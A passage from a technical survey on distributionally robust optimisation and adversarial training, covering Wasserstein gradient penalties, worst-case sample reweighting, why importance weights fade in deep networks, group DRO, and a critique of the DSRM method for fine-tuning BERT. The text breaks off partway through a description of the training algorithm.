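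Bui and colleagues prove that PGD training, TRADES and MART are all special cases of their Wasserstein problem, obtained by making the transport cost infinite beyond a distance of ε. TRADES adds a penalty to the clean loss for the change in the model's prediction between an input and its perturbed version. MART uses a similar penalty but gives more weight to inputs where the model assigns the correct label a low probability.

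The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 on the largest pixel change. The table compares each standard method with its distributional version. AutoAttack is a benchmark that combines four attacks.

| Method | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, distributional | Under AutoAttack, standard | Under AutoAttack, distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4% | 86.4% | 42.5% | 44.8% |
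| TRADES | 80.8% | 84.4% | 49.1% | 49.9% |
| MART | 81.9% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 49.1% |

AutoAttack ran on only 1,000 test images, so the gain for TRADES amounts to eight images. With a larger network and all 10,000 test images, the gains under AutoAttack were between 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. The method improved accuracy more against attacks stronger than those used in training. On MNIST, with a training budget of 0.3 and a PGD attack of 0.375, accuracy rose from 6.8% to 79.2%, though other attacks might find examples that PGD misses.

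It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from the Wasserstein formulation. Bui and colleagues report that the multiplier penalising movement of the inputs tends to fall to zero during training. At zero, the duality formula lets every input move any distance without penalty, so the number and size of the ascent steps must be keeping the perturbations small. The final perturbations were about 10% larger than the nominal budget, but their size alone doesn't explain the gain. Ordinary PGD training with budgets 10% and 20% larger reached 46.7% and 44.9% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while the distributional version reached 48.9%.

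### Small radii and the gradient penalty

Training with a fixed penalty weight also tended to flatten the loss around each input, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that these smaller input gradients are how their method resists gradient-based attacks. The duality formula shows why the gradient matters when the radius is small.

Over a short move of length t, the loss at sample i rises by at most about gᵢt, where

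$$
g_i=\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\rVert_*
$$

The star marks the dual norm, which gives the steepest rise in the loss per unit of distance. If d is the Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the gradient. If d is the largest change to any feature, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, because the attacker can change every feature at once.

For order 2, the attacker's largest gain over the current loss at sample i is therefore the maximum of gᵢt − λt², which is gᵢ²/(4λ), reached at distance t = gᵢ/(2λ). Let G be the root mean square of the gradient norms. The increase in the duality formula becomes λε² + G²/(4λ), which is smallest at λ = G/(2ε), where it equals εG. Halving the radius doubles this λ, which explains why Sinha's concavity condition restricts the method to small radii.

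The general result, for orders above 1, is

$$
\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1
$$

where o(ε) is an error that shrinks faster than ε. The lower the Wasserstein order, the more the penalty depends on the steepest samples, since a shared budget lets the attacker concentrate on them. Two samples with gradient norms of 1 and 7 illustrate this:

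| Ambiguity set | q | Penalty per unit of ε | Value for norms 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-infinity (adversarial loss) | 1 | Mean gradient norm | 4 |
| Order 2 | 2 | Root mean square | 5 |
| Order 1 | ∞ | Largest gradient norm | 7 |

The last row needs a qualification, because an order-1 attacker can move a little probability mass a long way, to places where the loss may be steeper than at any sample. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) therefore links order 1 to the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere, and order 2 to the gradients at the data.

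Training on the ordinary loss plus this penalty requires computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each input and then differentiating that gradient's norm with respect to the model's parameters, but it doesn't require perturbed inputs.

*Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) also shows that, to first order in the radius, the lowest worst-case loss comes from choosing the model with the smallest gradient penalty among those that minimise the ordinary loss. At very small radii, robust training therefore mainly selects among models with the same ordinary loss. Accepting a higher ordinary loss for more robustness improves the worst case only in the higher-order terms. Sauldubois (2026) gives an explicit formula for the second-order term in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust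 Optimization Problems*.

### Linear models, where the answer is exact

A linear classifier has the same gradient direction everywhere, so it needs no approximation. Let the labels be +1 and −1 and let the score be w·x + b. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and within the budget this change can be as low as −ε‖w‖₊ but no lower, where ‖w‖₊ is the dual norm of the weights. Hence

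$$
\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*,\qquad \lVert w\rVert_*=\lVert w\rVert_+
$$

The adversarial margin is the clean margin minus ε times the dual norm of the weights. For any loss that falls as the margin rises, the adversarial loss is exactly the loss at this reduced margin.

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w = (3, −4) has a clean margin of 0.6 on an example, and the budget is 0.1. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the dual norm of w is 5 and the margin falls by 0.5 to 0.1, so the classifier is still right. If it limits the largest change to either feature, the dual norm is 7 and the margin falls by 0.7 to −0.1, so the attack succeeds. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.44 to 0.64 in the first case and to 0.74 in the second.

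The order-1 ball also has an exact formula for the logistic loss with fixed labels. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt prove that the worst case is the ordinary loss plus ε times the dual norm of the weights. With the norm of 7, that gives 0.44 + 0.70 = 1.14, well above the adversarial loss of 0.74. The attacker approaches this value by moving a smaller and smaller share of the mass further and further to the wrong side of the boundary, where the logistic loss rises most steeply.

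Adversarially trained models often overfit badly, so Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, add protection against sampling error. They place an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the training data and minimise the worst-case adversarial loss within it, while the per-input budget still protects against attacks. The adversarial logistic loss is still convex and has a limited slope, so the combined problem is convex and standard solvers can handle it. This depends on the model being linear.

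### Dividing a shared budget by gradient

For neural networks, the small-radius expansion also shows how to construct an attack. At order 2, the attack moves sample i by about εgᵢ/G, so inputs with the steepest gradients move furthest. In 2023 Bai and colleagues used this to build the shared-budget attack whose CIFAR-10 results appeared in the previous section. Their attack repeats small steps of this kind and keeps the whole set of perturbed images within the Wasserstein ball. At order infinity, with a limit on the largest pixel change, it becomes ordinary PGD.

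Their 2025 method trains against that attack. It replaces the per-input search in TRADES with 20 steps of the shared-budget search. Dividing the budget correctly would require the gradients of the whole training set after every update, so Bai and colleagues estimate G from a random 10% of it and give each batch a budget in proportion to its own gradients. They used the method to fine-tune five robust networks for at most 20 passes through 40,000 original CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255:

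| Data used before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Per-input attack | Order-2 shared-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images (TRADES network) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Original images (newer network) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra external images | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images (network 1) | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
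| 20 million synthetic images (network 2) | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Fine-tuning made all five networks more robust to the shared-budget attack but lowered their clean accuracy. The two networks trained only on the original images also became more robust to per-input attacks. The other three lost 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points of accuracy under per-input attacks, perhaps because fine-tuning did not include the extra data they were first trained on.

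The table compares each network with an earlier version of itself, so additional training of any kind may account for some of the improvement. The shared-budget results are also upper estimates, measured with the same type of attack that the networks trained against. Le and colleagues developed a stronger attack, which searches for the nearest misclassified inputs and then calculates how much mass to move to each. At order 2, it reduced accuracy more than the 2023 attack did on every network they tested.

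### How good the gradient penalty is

All of these methods for training neural networks still generate perturbed inputs. Training with a Wasserstein ball avoids them only when a gradient penalty replaces them, so its value as an alternative to adversarial training depends on how accurately the penalty approximates their effect.

For smooth losses, the gradient penalty's error is small when the radius ε is small. If the input gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, a straight-line estimate of the loss over a distance t is wrong by at most Kt²/2. Averaged over the samples, the error is at most Kε²/2 for Wasserstein distances of order 2 and above, which is consistent with the bound proportional to ε² that Kuhn and colleagues derive. The penalty is therefore reliable while Kε is small compared with the typical gradient norm. K may be very large for deep networks, and ReLU networks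 have no finite K.

The penalty can also miss a steep rise that begins just beyond the training input. With all ten points at 0.05, the error rate has zero slope at every point, so the expansion predicts no increase at any radius. For the W-infinity ball, that prediction is correct below a radius of 0.05, but at 0.05 the worst case jumps from 0% to 100%. Networks with gradient masking have the same problem, because their loss can be flat at the training inputs and steep nearby.

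Bai and colleagues measured the approximation on CIFAR-10 in 2023, using the expansion to estimate a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The estimate takes about half a second for 100 images on a widely used architecture, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. They found it reliable at small budgets. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, it was too optimistic for some networks, exceeding their accuracy under an actual attack. The results of Mądry and colleagues suggest a similar limit, since the one-step attack makes the best move according to the same straight-line approximation and still found fewer errors than PGD. It takes experiments to determine whether a network trained on the penalty alone can still resist such attacks.

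## What reweighting bounds and what it changes in a trained network

A gradient penalty needs no perturbed inputs, but it uses the slope of the loss around each training input. Reweighting uses only the loss at each input. A formula gives the worst-case weights, so training takes little more compute than usual. But the resulting worst-case loss does not bound the adversarial loss, and in a large network trained for long enough, the weights may barely affect the final model.

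### Three formulas for the worst-case weights

For a fixed model, let ℓᵢ be the loss on training sample i. Ordinary training gives each of the n samples a weight of 1/n. The worst-case distribution has weights qᵢ that sum to 1 and make the weighted loss Σqᵢℓᵢ as high as the ambiguity set allows.

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, put a price γ on departing from equal weights, much as the transport formula put a price on moving inputs. The worst weights then maximise Σqᵢℓᵢ − γΣqᵢ log(nqᵢ). At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one sample to another gains nothing, so ℓᵢ − γ log(nqᵢ) has the same value for every sample. Solving for the weights gives

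$$
q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\gamma}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j/\gamma}}
$$

γ acts as a temperature. The weights are nearly equal when γ is high, and they concentrate on the sample with the highest loss as γ falls towards zero. A larger radius means a lower γ, which Hu and colleagues find by binary search.

The chi-square penalty is quadratic in the weights, so the same argument makes each weight a linear function of the loss:

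$$
q_i=\frac1n\left(1+\sqrt{\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\right)
$$

The worst-case loss is ℓ̄ + s√ρ, where ρ is the radius and ℓ̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the training losses. The formula holds as long as no weight comes out negative, which is usually true when the radius is small. At larger radii, samples with a loss below some threshold get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to how far their loss exceeds it.

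Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of n samples. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) write it as a reweighting problem in which no sample's weight may exceed 1/(αn). If αn is a whole number, the αn samples with the highest losses each get weight 1/(αn) and the rest get zero weight.

Applied to the earlier example of four samples with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, the three formulas give:

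| Ambiguity set | Weight of each low-loss sample | Weight of the high-loss sample | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, radius 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.17 on average | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Kullback-Leibler, temperature 1 (radius 0.31) | 0.13 | 0.62 | 1.20 |

Working out these weights takes a negligible amount of time next to computing the losses and their gradients.

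### Why the worst case does not cover adversarial examples

None of the three formulas can give weight to an input outside the training set, whatever the radius or temperature.

In the earlier example, the classifier predicts "positive" when x is above 0, so it labels all ten positive points at x = 0.05 correctly. Its error is therefore 0% under every weighting of those points, but an attacker who can shift each point by up to 0.1 can move them all below 0 and raise the error to 100%.

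The failure also occurs with a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss. Suppose training uses this loss and the classifier's score is 100x. Each point has a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, so every weighted average is also 0.007. Moving the points to −0.05 raises the loss to 5.007. In general, a reweighted loss cannot exceed the highest loss on any training sample, but the adversarial loss can.

The reweighted loss can also be higher than the adversarial loss, so neither bounds the other without further assumptions. If nine positive points are at 1 and one is at −0.5, the ordinary error is 10%. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 cannot raise this, so the adversarial error is also 10%, but CVaR over the worst tenth is 100%.

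Ordinary datasets do not contain the worst neighbour of every input, so reweighting cannot shift weight onto those neighbours. It could if the training set already included them, correctly labelled.

Reweighting bounds the loss on subgroups of the data. Suppose that a collection of reviews mixes several dialects and that the rarest accounts for a fraction α of them. Restricting the collection to that dialect multiplies the weight of its reviews by 1/α and sets all other weights to zero. CVaR at level α allows this change, so it is at least as high as the average loss on that dialect or on any more common one. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this and a similar bound for chi-square sets. The bound holds even if the reviews are not labelled by dialect.

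But the samples with the highest losses may be mistakes in the data. Zhai and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. CVaR and chi-square training both gave lower accuracy than ERM, on average and for the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between passes through the data. Removing 1,000 of the 5,049 training samples, chosen because an ordinary model fitted them badly, made both methods stable. Flipping a fifth of the remaining labels made them unstable again. *DORO* proposes ignoring a small fraction of the highest-loss samples and taking the worst case over the rest.

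### Worst-case error ranks classifiers by their ordinary error

Hu and colleagues found a further limitation that applies even when the only concern is a shift in the weights. They proved that, under the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error over an f-divergence set increases with the ordinary error, so a classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

This is because the 0–1 loss takes only two values. All misclassified samples have a loss of 1, so moving weight among them doesn't change the expected loss, and because f is convex, sharing weight equally among them never increases the divergence. The same is true of the correctly classified samples. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the proportion of samples the classifier gets wrong. Hu and colleagues show that, until the worst-case error rate reaches 100%, it increases strictly with this proportion.

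CVaR makes the relationship especially simple. If the ordinary error is e, the worst-case error is e/α, up to a maximum of 100%. With an error of 4% and α = 20%, the worst fifth of the data contains all the mistakes, and they make up a fifth of it, so the worst-case error is 20%. The chi-square formula above gives a different curve with the same ordering:

| Ordinary error | CVaR, worst 20% | Chi-square, radius 1 |
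|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 23.6% |
| 6% | 30% | 29.7% |
| 25% | 100% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 100% | 89.0% |

CVaR ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error until that error reaches α, after which all classifiers have the same CVaR. A designer who chooses between trained models, or between settings such as regularisation strength, by worst-case reweighted error will make the same choice as one who uses ordinary error.

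Adversarial error does not follow ordinary error in this way. Two classifiers that each get 4% of clean inputs wrong can have very different error rates under attack, depending on how many of the inputs they classify correctly lie close to a decision boundary.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* avoids the theorem by picking a classifier at random for each prediction. For example, five classifiers might each be 90% accurate, with mistakes that never overlap. Each one alone misclassifies all of its worst tenth of the data. If the system picks one at random each time, every sample has at most a 20% chance of error, so the expected error on the worst tenth is 20%, and average accuracy is still 90%. This spreads the errors more evenly over the existing inputs, but it gives no guarantee about perturbed ones.

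### Training with a smooth loss

Networks train on surrogate losses such as cross-entropy rather than on the 0–1 loss, so Hu and colleagues studied those too. They prove that, in an idealised setting where the learner knows the true data distribution and can choose any function, the reweighted problem has a solution that predicts the same labels as the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible ordinary error on the training distribution.

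Their other result covers finite datasets and any differentiable model with a single output score, including deep networks. Every stationary point of the reweighted problem is also a stationary point of ordinary, unweighted training with a steeper loss. This is because each sample contributes its weight times the gradient of its loss. Since worst-case weights increase with the loss, this product is the gradient of another loss function that penalises large errors more heavily.

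For example, Kullback-Leibler weights at temperature 1 give the logistic loss the same gradient as the exponential loss, up to a scale factor. For a sample with margin m, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the weight is proportional to the exponential of this, 1 + e^(−m). Multiplying 1 + e^(−m) by the gradient of the logistic loss gives −e^(−m), which is the gradient of the exponential loss, e^(−m). For a sample on the wrong side of the boundary with a margin of −3, the logistic loss is 3.0 and the exponential loss is 20.1, so reweighting makes training far more sensitive to mislabelled samples.

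A reweighted model can therefore differ from the ordinary one, but ordinary training with a different loss could also have found it. These results cover shifts in the example weights, not perturbed inputs, so a steeper loss might still happen to make a network harder to attack.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets and found that Kullback-Leibler reweighting increased the ordinary test error on all of them. The error rose from 10.0% to 11.5% on MNIST and from 25.2% to 30.8% on a set of satellite images.

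Their remedy is to have the designer divide the data into groups, for instance by class or by the time and place of collection, and to require all samples in a group to have the same relative weight. The worst-case distribution can then change how common each group is, but it can't put extra weight on individual mistakes. For chi-square sets of moderate radius ρ, the new worst-case error is the ordinary error plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the error across groups.

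This can change the ranking of classifiers. Suppose two groups are equally large and ρ is 0.5. A classifier with errors of 2% and 16% has an ordinary error of 9% and a worst-case error of about 14%. One with an error of 10% in both groups has a worst-case error of 10%, so it ranks higher despite its higher ordinary error. On a dataset of handwritten letters, Hu and colleagues measured the worst-case error under changes in the class proportions. It was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for reweighting individual samples and 22.5% for reweighting groups. Ordinary error rose from 14.3% with ERM to 19.3% with group reweighting.

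### Weights that fade during training

Linear classifiers often have to misclassify some training samples, and the sample weights influence which ones. A large neural network can usually fit every training sample, and when it does, there are no training mistakes for the weights to influence. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested what effect the weights have in that case.

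In one experiment, a convolutional network learned to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. Across runs, one class counted up to 256 times as much as the other in the loss. Early in training the weights had a strong effect, and networks labelled more test images as dogs when dogs were weighted heavily. The effect shrank with further training, and after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship between the weights and the predictions.

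The networks also largely agreed on individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The comparison is slightly uneven because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random variation. Even so, extreme differences in weighting had very little effect.

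The same happened with BERT when Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not preserve the effect of reweighting. L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, and batch normalisation preserved some of it. Removing samples from one class also had a lasting effect, unlike reducing their weight.

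A small example shows why the effect of reweighting fades during training. The data are one positive point at x = 1 and one negative point at x = −1, and the positive point has 256 times the weight. The classifier's score is ax + b, and training minimises the exponential loss. For a given slope a, the best offset is b = ½ log 256, or about 2.8, so the decision boundary is at about −2.8/a. With a slope of 5, the boundary is at −0.55, much closer to the negative point. But training can always reduce the loss further by increasing the slope, which moves the boundary towards the midpoint, 0. At a slope of 50, it is at −0.055. The weight adds a fixed amount to the score, which matters less as the scores get larger.

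Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, sought a mathematical explanation for Byrd and Lipton's findings. For linear classifiers and fixed weights, they proved that weighted and unweighted training by gradient descent both converge to the max-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training points as far from the boundary as possible. In this simple case, unweighted training therefore eventually finds the linear classifier that withstands the largest Euclidean perturbation of every training point, because that is also the max-margin classifier.

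### Why changing weights do not help either

DRO recalculates its weights as the model improves instead of keeping them fixed, which might prevent their effect from fading. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to methods with changing weights. Its definition of generalised reweighting covers any algorithm that gives each sample a weight at every step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This includes ERM, fixed weights, CVaR and other forms of DRO that reweight the training data.

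The argument starts with a linear model that has more parameters than training samples and uses the squared loss. Each gradient step changes the parameters by

$$
\theta^{(t+1)}-\theta^{(t)}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i
$$

where η is the learning rate. The right-hand side is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The weights influence the multiples, but every step stays within the span of the inputs, the set of all such sums. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that training can reach from its starting position fits all the labels. Any method that brings the training loss to zero must end there.

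Suppose the two training inputs are (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label −1, and training starts with all parameters at zero. Every parameter vector that training can reach has the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1). Fitting the labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so a = 1 and b = −1, which gives (1, −1, 0). Other vectors also fit both labels, including (2, 0, −1), but training can't reach them however the two examples are weighted.

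Zhai and colleagues prove that the training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small and each sample's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR may violate the condition on the weights, because it gives most samples a weight of zero at any one time. The argument about the end point still applies to CVaR whenever the training loss reaches zero.

They demonstrated the result on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters separately with ERM, with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and with a form of DRO that kept adjusting those weights during training. All three runs converged to the same parameters.

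For neural networks, the proof relies on the network being very wide, because its parameters then move so little during training that its output is almost a linear function of them. The span argument then applies, with each input replaced by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. Zhai and colleagues show that, with the squared loss, if a reweighted network and an ERM network start from the same parameters, the difference between their final outputs shrinks towards zero as the width grows.

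This bound holds for every input of length at most 1, including perturbed inputs and inputs that don't resemble the data. Under the theorem's conditions, reweighting can therefore hardly change accuracy under attack, except on inputs where the output is very close to the decision boundary.

Classification with the logistic loss is harder to analyse because the parameters grow without limit. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues extend the max-margin result to example weights that change during training but converge to positive values. For wide networks, they need L2 regularisation to keep the parameters finite. If the regularisation is weak enough to leave the training loss close to zero, the network's output has the same sign as that of a max-margin model that ignores the example weights, except on inputs where that model's margin is small.

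### How to make weights matter

All these results assume that the model fits the training data almost perfectly, so one way to preserve the effect of the weights is to prevent that fit. In the six-image experiment, L2 regularisation with a strength of 0.1 did not change the outcome. With a strength of 10, the three methods reached different parameters, but none brought the training loss to zero.

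In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst of several predefined groups and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. In each of their three datasets, a misleading clue predicts the label for most samples but fails for a small group. The Waterbirds images usually show water birds against water and land birds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Its smallest group, in which the second sentence contains such a word but does follow from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training samples.

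The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, with ERM before the arrow and group DRO after it:

| Dataset | Standard training | Strong L2 regularisation | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% → 76.9% | 21.3% → 84.6% | 6.7% → 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% → 41.1% | 37.8% → 86.7% | 25.0% → 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (BERT) | 65.7% → 66.4% | no benefit | 66.0% → 77.7% |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training samples in every group correctly, and group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. When regularisation or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, group DRO helped on all three datasets. Some of the largest gaps between the methods arose because ERM became much worse under the same restrictions. Early-stopped group DRO beat the best ERM result for each dataset by 26, 47 and 12 percentage points.

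These gains depend on group labels in the training data, although the labels can be imperfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, accuracy on the worst of the original groups was still 78.9%.

The weights also had to adapt during training to improve accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately on MultiNLI. Sampling every group equally often throughout training gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. They also constructed a small non-convex problem in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while training with any fixed weights gives 1.0.

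Another way to preserve the weights' effect is to use a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially, as Zhai and colleagues discuss. If the loss for the earlier two points at 1 and −1 is 1/m for margins m above 1, a weight of 256 on the positive point and a slope of 50 put the best boundary at −0.88. The boundary stays there however steep the slope becomes. With this loss, the weight multiplies the margin by a constant factor, so its effect does not fade as the margins grow.

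Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, compared the logistic and power-law losses on the six MNIST images, after rescaling each model's parameters to length 1. With the logistic loss, the ERM parameters were about 0.06 away from those of the two reweighting methods when training stopped. With the power-law loss, the distance exceeded 0.22 and was still growing.

### What this means for brief fine-tuning

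Researchers who adapt BERT to a new task usually train it for only three or four passes through the data. This meets some of the conditions behind the fading results and breaks others:

| Condition | Brief fine-tuning of BERT |
|---|---|
| More parameters than training samples | Met |
| No strong L2 regularisation | Usually met; dropout does not preserve the weights |
| Training continues until the loss is close to zero | Usually broken |
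| A linear model or a very wide, fully connected network | Broken; BERT has a different architecture and a fixed width |
| Each sample's weight settles at a positive value | Depends on the reweighting method |

Training time matters most to whether sample weights affect a network. After three passes through MultiNLI, the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues still misclassified 8.5% of its training samples. Byrd and Lipton found that BERT needed more than 100 passes before the predictions of the most unevenly weighted models settled. They also found that the weights stop mattering only long after a network has fitted every training sample. The weights could therefore still have an effect even on an easy dataset that BERT learns almost perfectly in a few passes.

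On MultiNLI, too, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 11.7 percentage points after three passes over the training data, but by only 0.7 after twenty. The theorems of Zhai and colleagues are therefore no reason to expect a method such as DSRM, which reweights clean samples during fine-tuning, to produce the same model as ordinary training.

Changing the trained model does not necessarily make it more robust. Sagawa and colleagues tested BERT on unperturbed sentences from groups it had seen in training, which is the kind of shift that reweighting can represent. Training for less time does not add perturbed sentences to the ambiguity set or make the reweighted loss an upper bound on the adversarial loss. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites some evidence of an indirect benefit, from 2022 work in which learned weights improved robustness to adversarial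 attacks.

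## Distribution shift risk minimisation: derivation, algorithm and results

DSRM starts from a valid upper bound on the adversarial loss, but its training algorithm does not minimise that bound. Gao and colleagues limit the worst-case distribution to existing sentences and derive a formula for the weights. Their algorithm computes the weights differently and can give more weight to different sentences than the formula would.

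### From worst neighbours to an upper bound

The derivation treats a text as a set of embeddings, the vectors that represent its words inside BERT. For a fixed model θ, Gao and colleagues define a map that sends each input to its worst neighbour within the perturbation budget:

$$
f(x,y)=x+\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)
$$

A worst neighbour exists because the loss is continuous. Let $P_f$ be the distribution of the inputs after the map has moved them. The adversarial loss ρ(θ) is then an ordinary expected loss under this new distribution:

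$$
\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\big[L(\theta,f(x,y),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_f}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]
$$

Finding $P_f$ is still as hard as the original inner maximisation, so Gao and colleagues ask only how far it can be from the clean data. The map f moves no input further than ε, which limits the Wasserstein distance:

$$
W_p(P_0,P_f)\le\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\lVert x-f(x,y)\rVert_p^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon
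$$

Here p is both the order of the Wasserstein distance and the type of norm that limits the perturbation. Since $P_f$ lies in the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, the worst distribution in the ball must give a loss at least as high:

$$
\rho(\theta)\;\le\;\rho_{DS}(\theta)=\max_{W_p(P_0,P_t)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]
$$

This is the finite-order bound proved earlier, applied to embeddings. It covers a swapped word only if the new word's vector lies within ε of the old one. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *SemRoDe* that word swaps often move the embeddings further than the limits adversarial training usually sets. At those limits, even the exact bound would not cover many of the attacks used to test text classifiers.

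### Where the bound fails

To train on finite data, Gao and colleagues replace the expectation with a weighted sum over the training samples:

$$
\rho_{DS}(\theta)\approx\max_{W_p(P_0,P_t)\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}P_t(x_i)\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i)
$$

Here n is the number of sentences in a training batch, usually 16, and the sum is over only those sentences.

The bound fails at this step because it depended on $P_f$ being one of the distributions in the ball, and $P_f$ places its mass on perturbed inputs, which the sum leaves out. The new maximum is taken over fewer distributions, so it cannot exceed the true worst case over the ball. It can be lower than the adversarial loss, as in the earlier example of ten points just above the decision boundary.

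If the distance between embeddings still set the transport cost, the finite version would also allow very little reweighting, because weight would have to move the full distance from one sentence to another. For two reviews 10 units apart, an order-2 ball of radius 0.2 allows at most (0.2/10)² = 0.0004 of the total weight to move between them. The same ball allows far more weight to move short distances to new points, which is the kind of move an attacker makes.

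Gao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using a metric that "treats all data pairs equally". Moving weight between two nearly identical reviews counts as much towards ε as moving it between two unrelated ones. This allows larger weight changes, but ε no longer measures how far an attacker can move an embedding. If every pair is one unit apart and the order is 1, ε is the total share of weight that may move.

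### The closed-form weights

For a fixed model, the weighted loss is linear in the weights, and its gradient with respect to them is the vector of sample losses, ℓ. Gao and colleagues start from equal weights and move a distance ε along this vector:

$$
P_f^*=\frac1n+\varepsilon\,\frac{\ell}{\lVert\ell\rVert}
$$

Suppose four samples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, so the loss vector has a length of about 2.05. With ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.26, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44, which sum to 1.26 and so are not a probability distribution. Because losses are never negative, the formula never lowers a sample's weight. If all four losses were equal, it would give every sample a weight of 0.35, which increases the total weight by 40% without shifting the distribution.

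There are two natural ways to correct this. One is to keep the limit on the Euclidean distance from equal weights but require the weights to sum to 1. This gives the chi-square formula from the previous section, with a radius of nε², or 0.16 here. The other is to solve the order-1 Wasserstein problem with all pairs equally far apart. Its solution moves 0.2 of the weight from the sample with the lowest loss to the one with the highest.

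| Rule, with ε = 0.2 | Weights | Total weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.26, 0.27, 0.29, 0.44 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Chi-square | 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein, all pairs equal | 0.05, 0.25, 0.25, 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

The published formula therefore does not solve the Wasserstein problem that it came from. All three rules favour samples with high losses.

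### The training algorithm

The published algorithm is more elaborate than any of these rules. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data as a held-out set. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training sentences and give each one a weight of 1.
2. Update a copy of the model on this batch, as in ordinary training. This is the virtual update.
3. Compute the updated copy's loss on a batch of held-out sentences.
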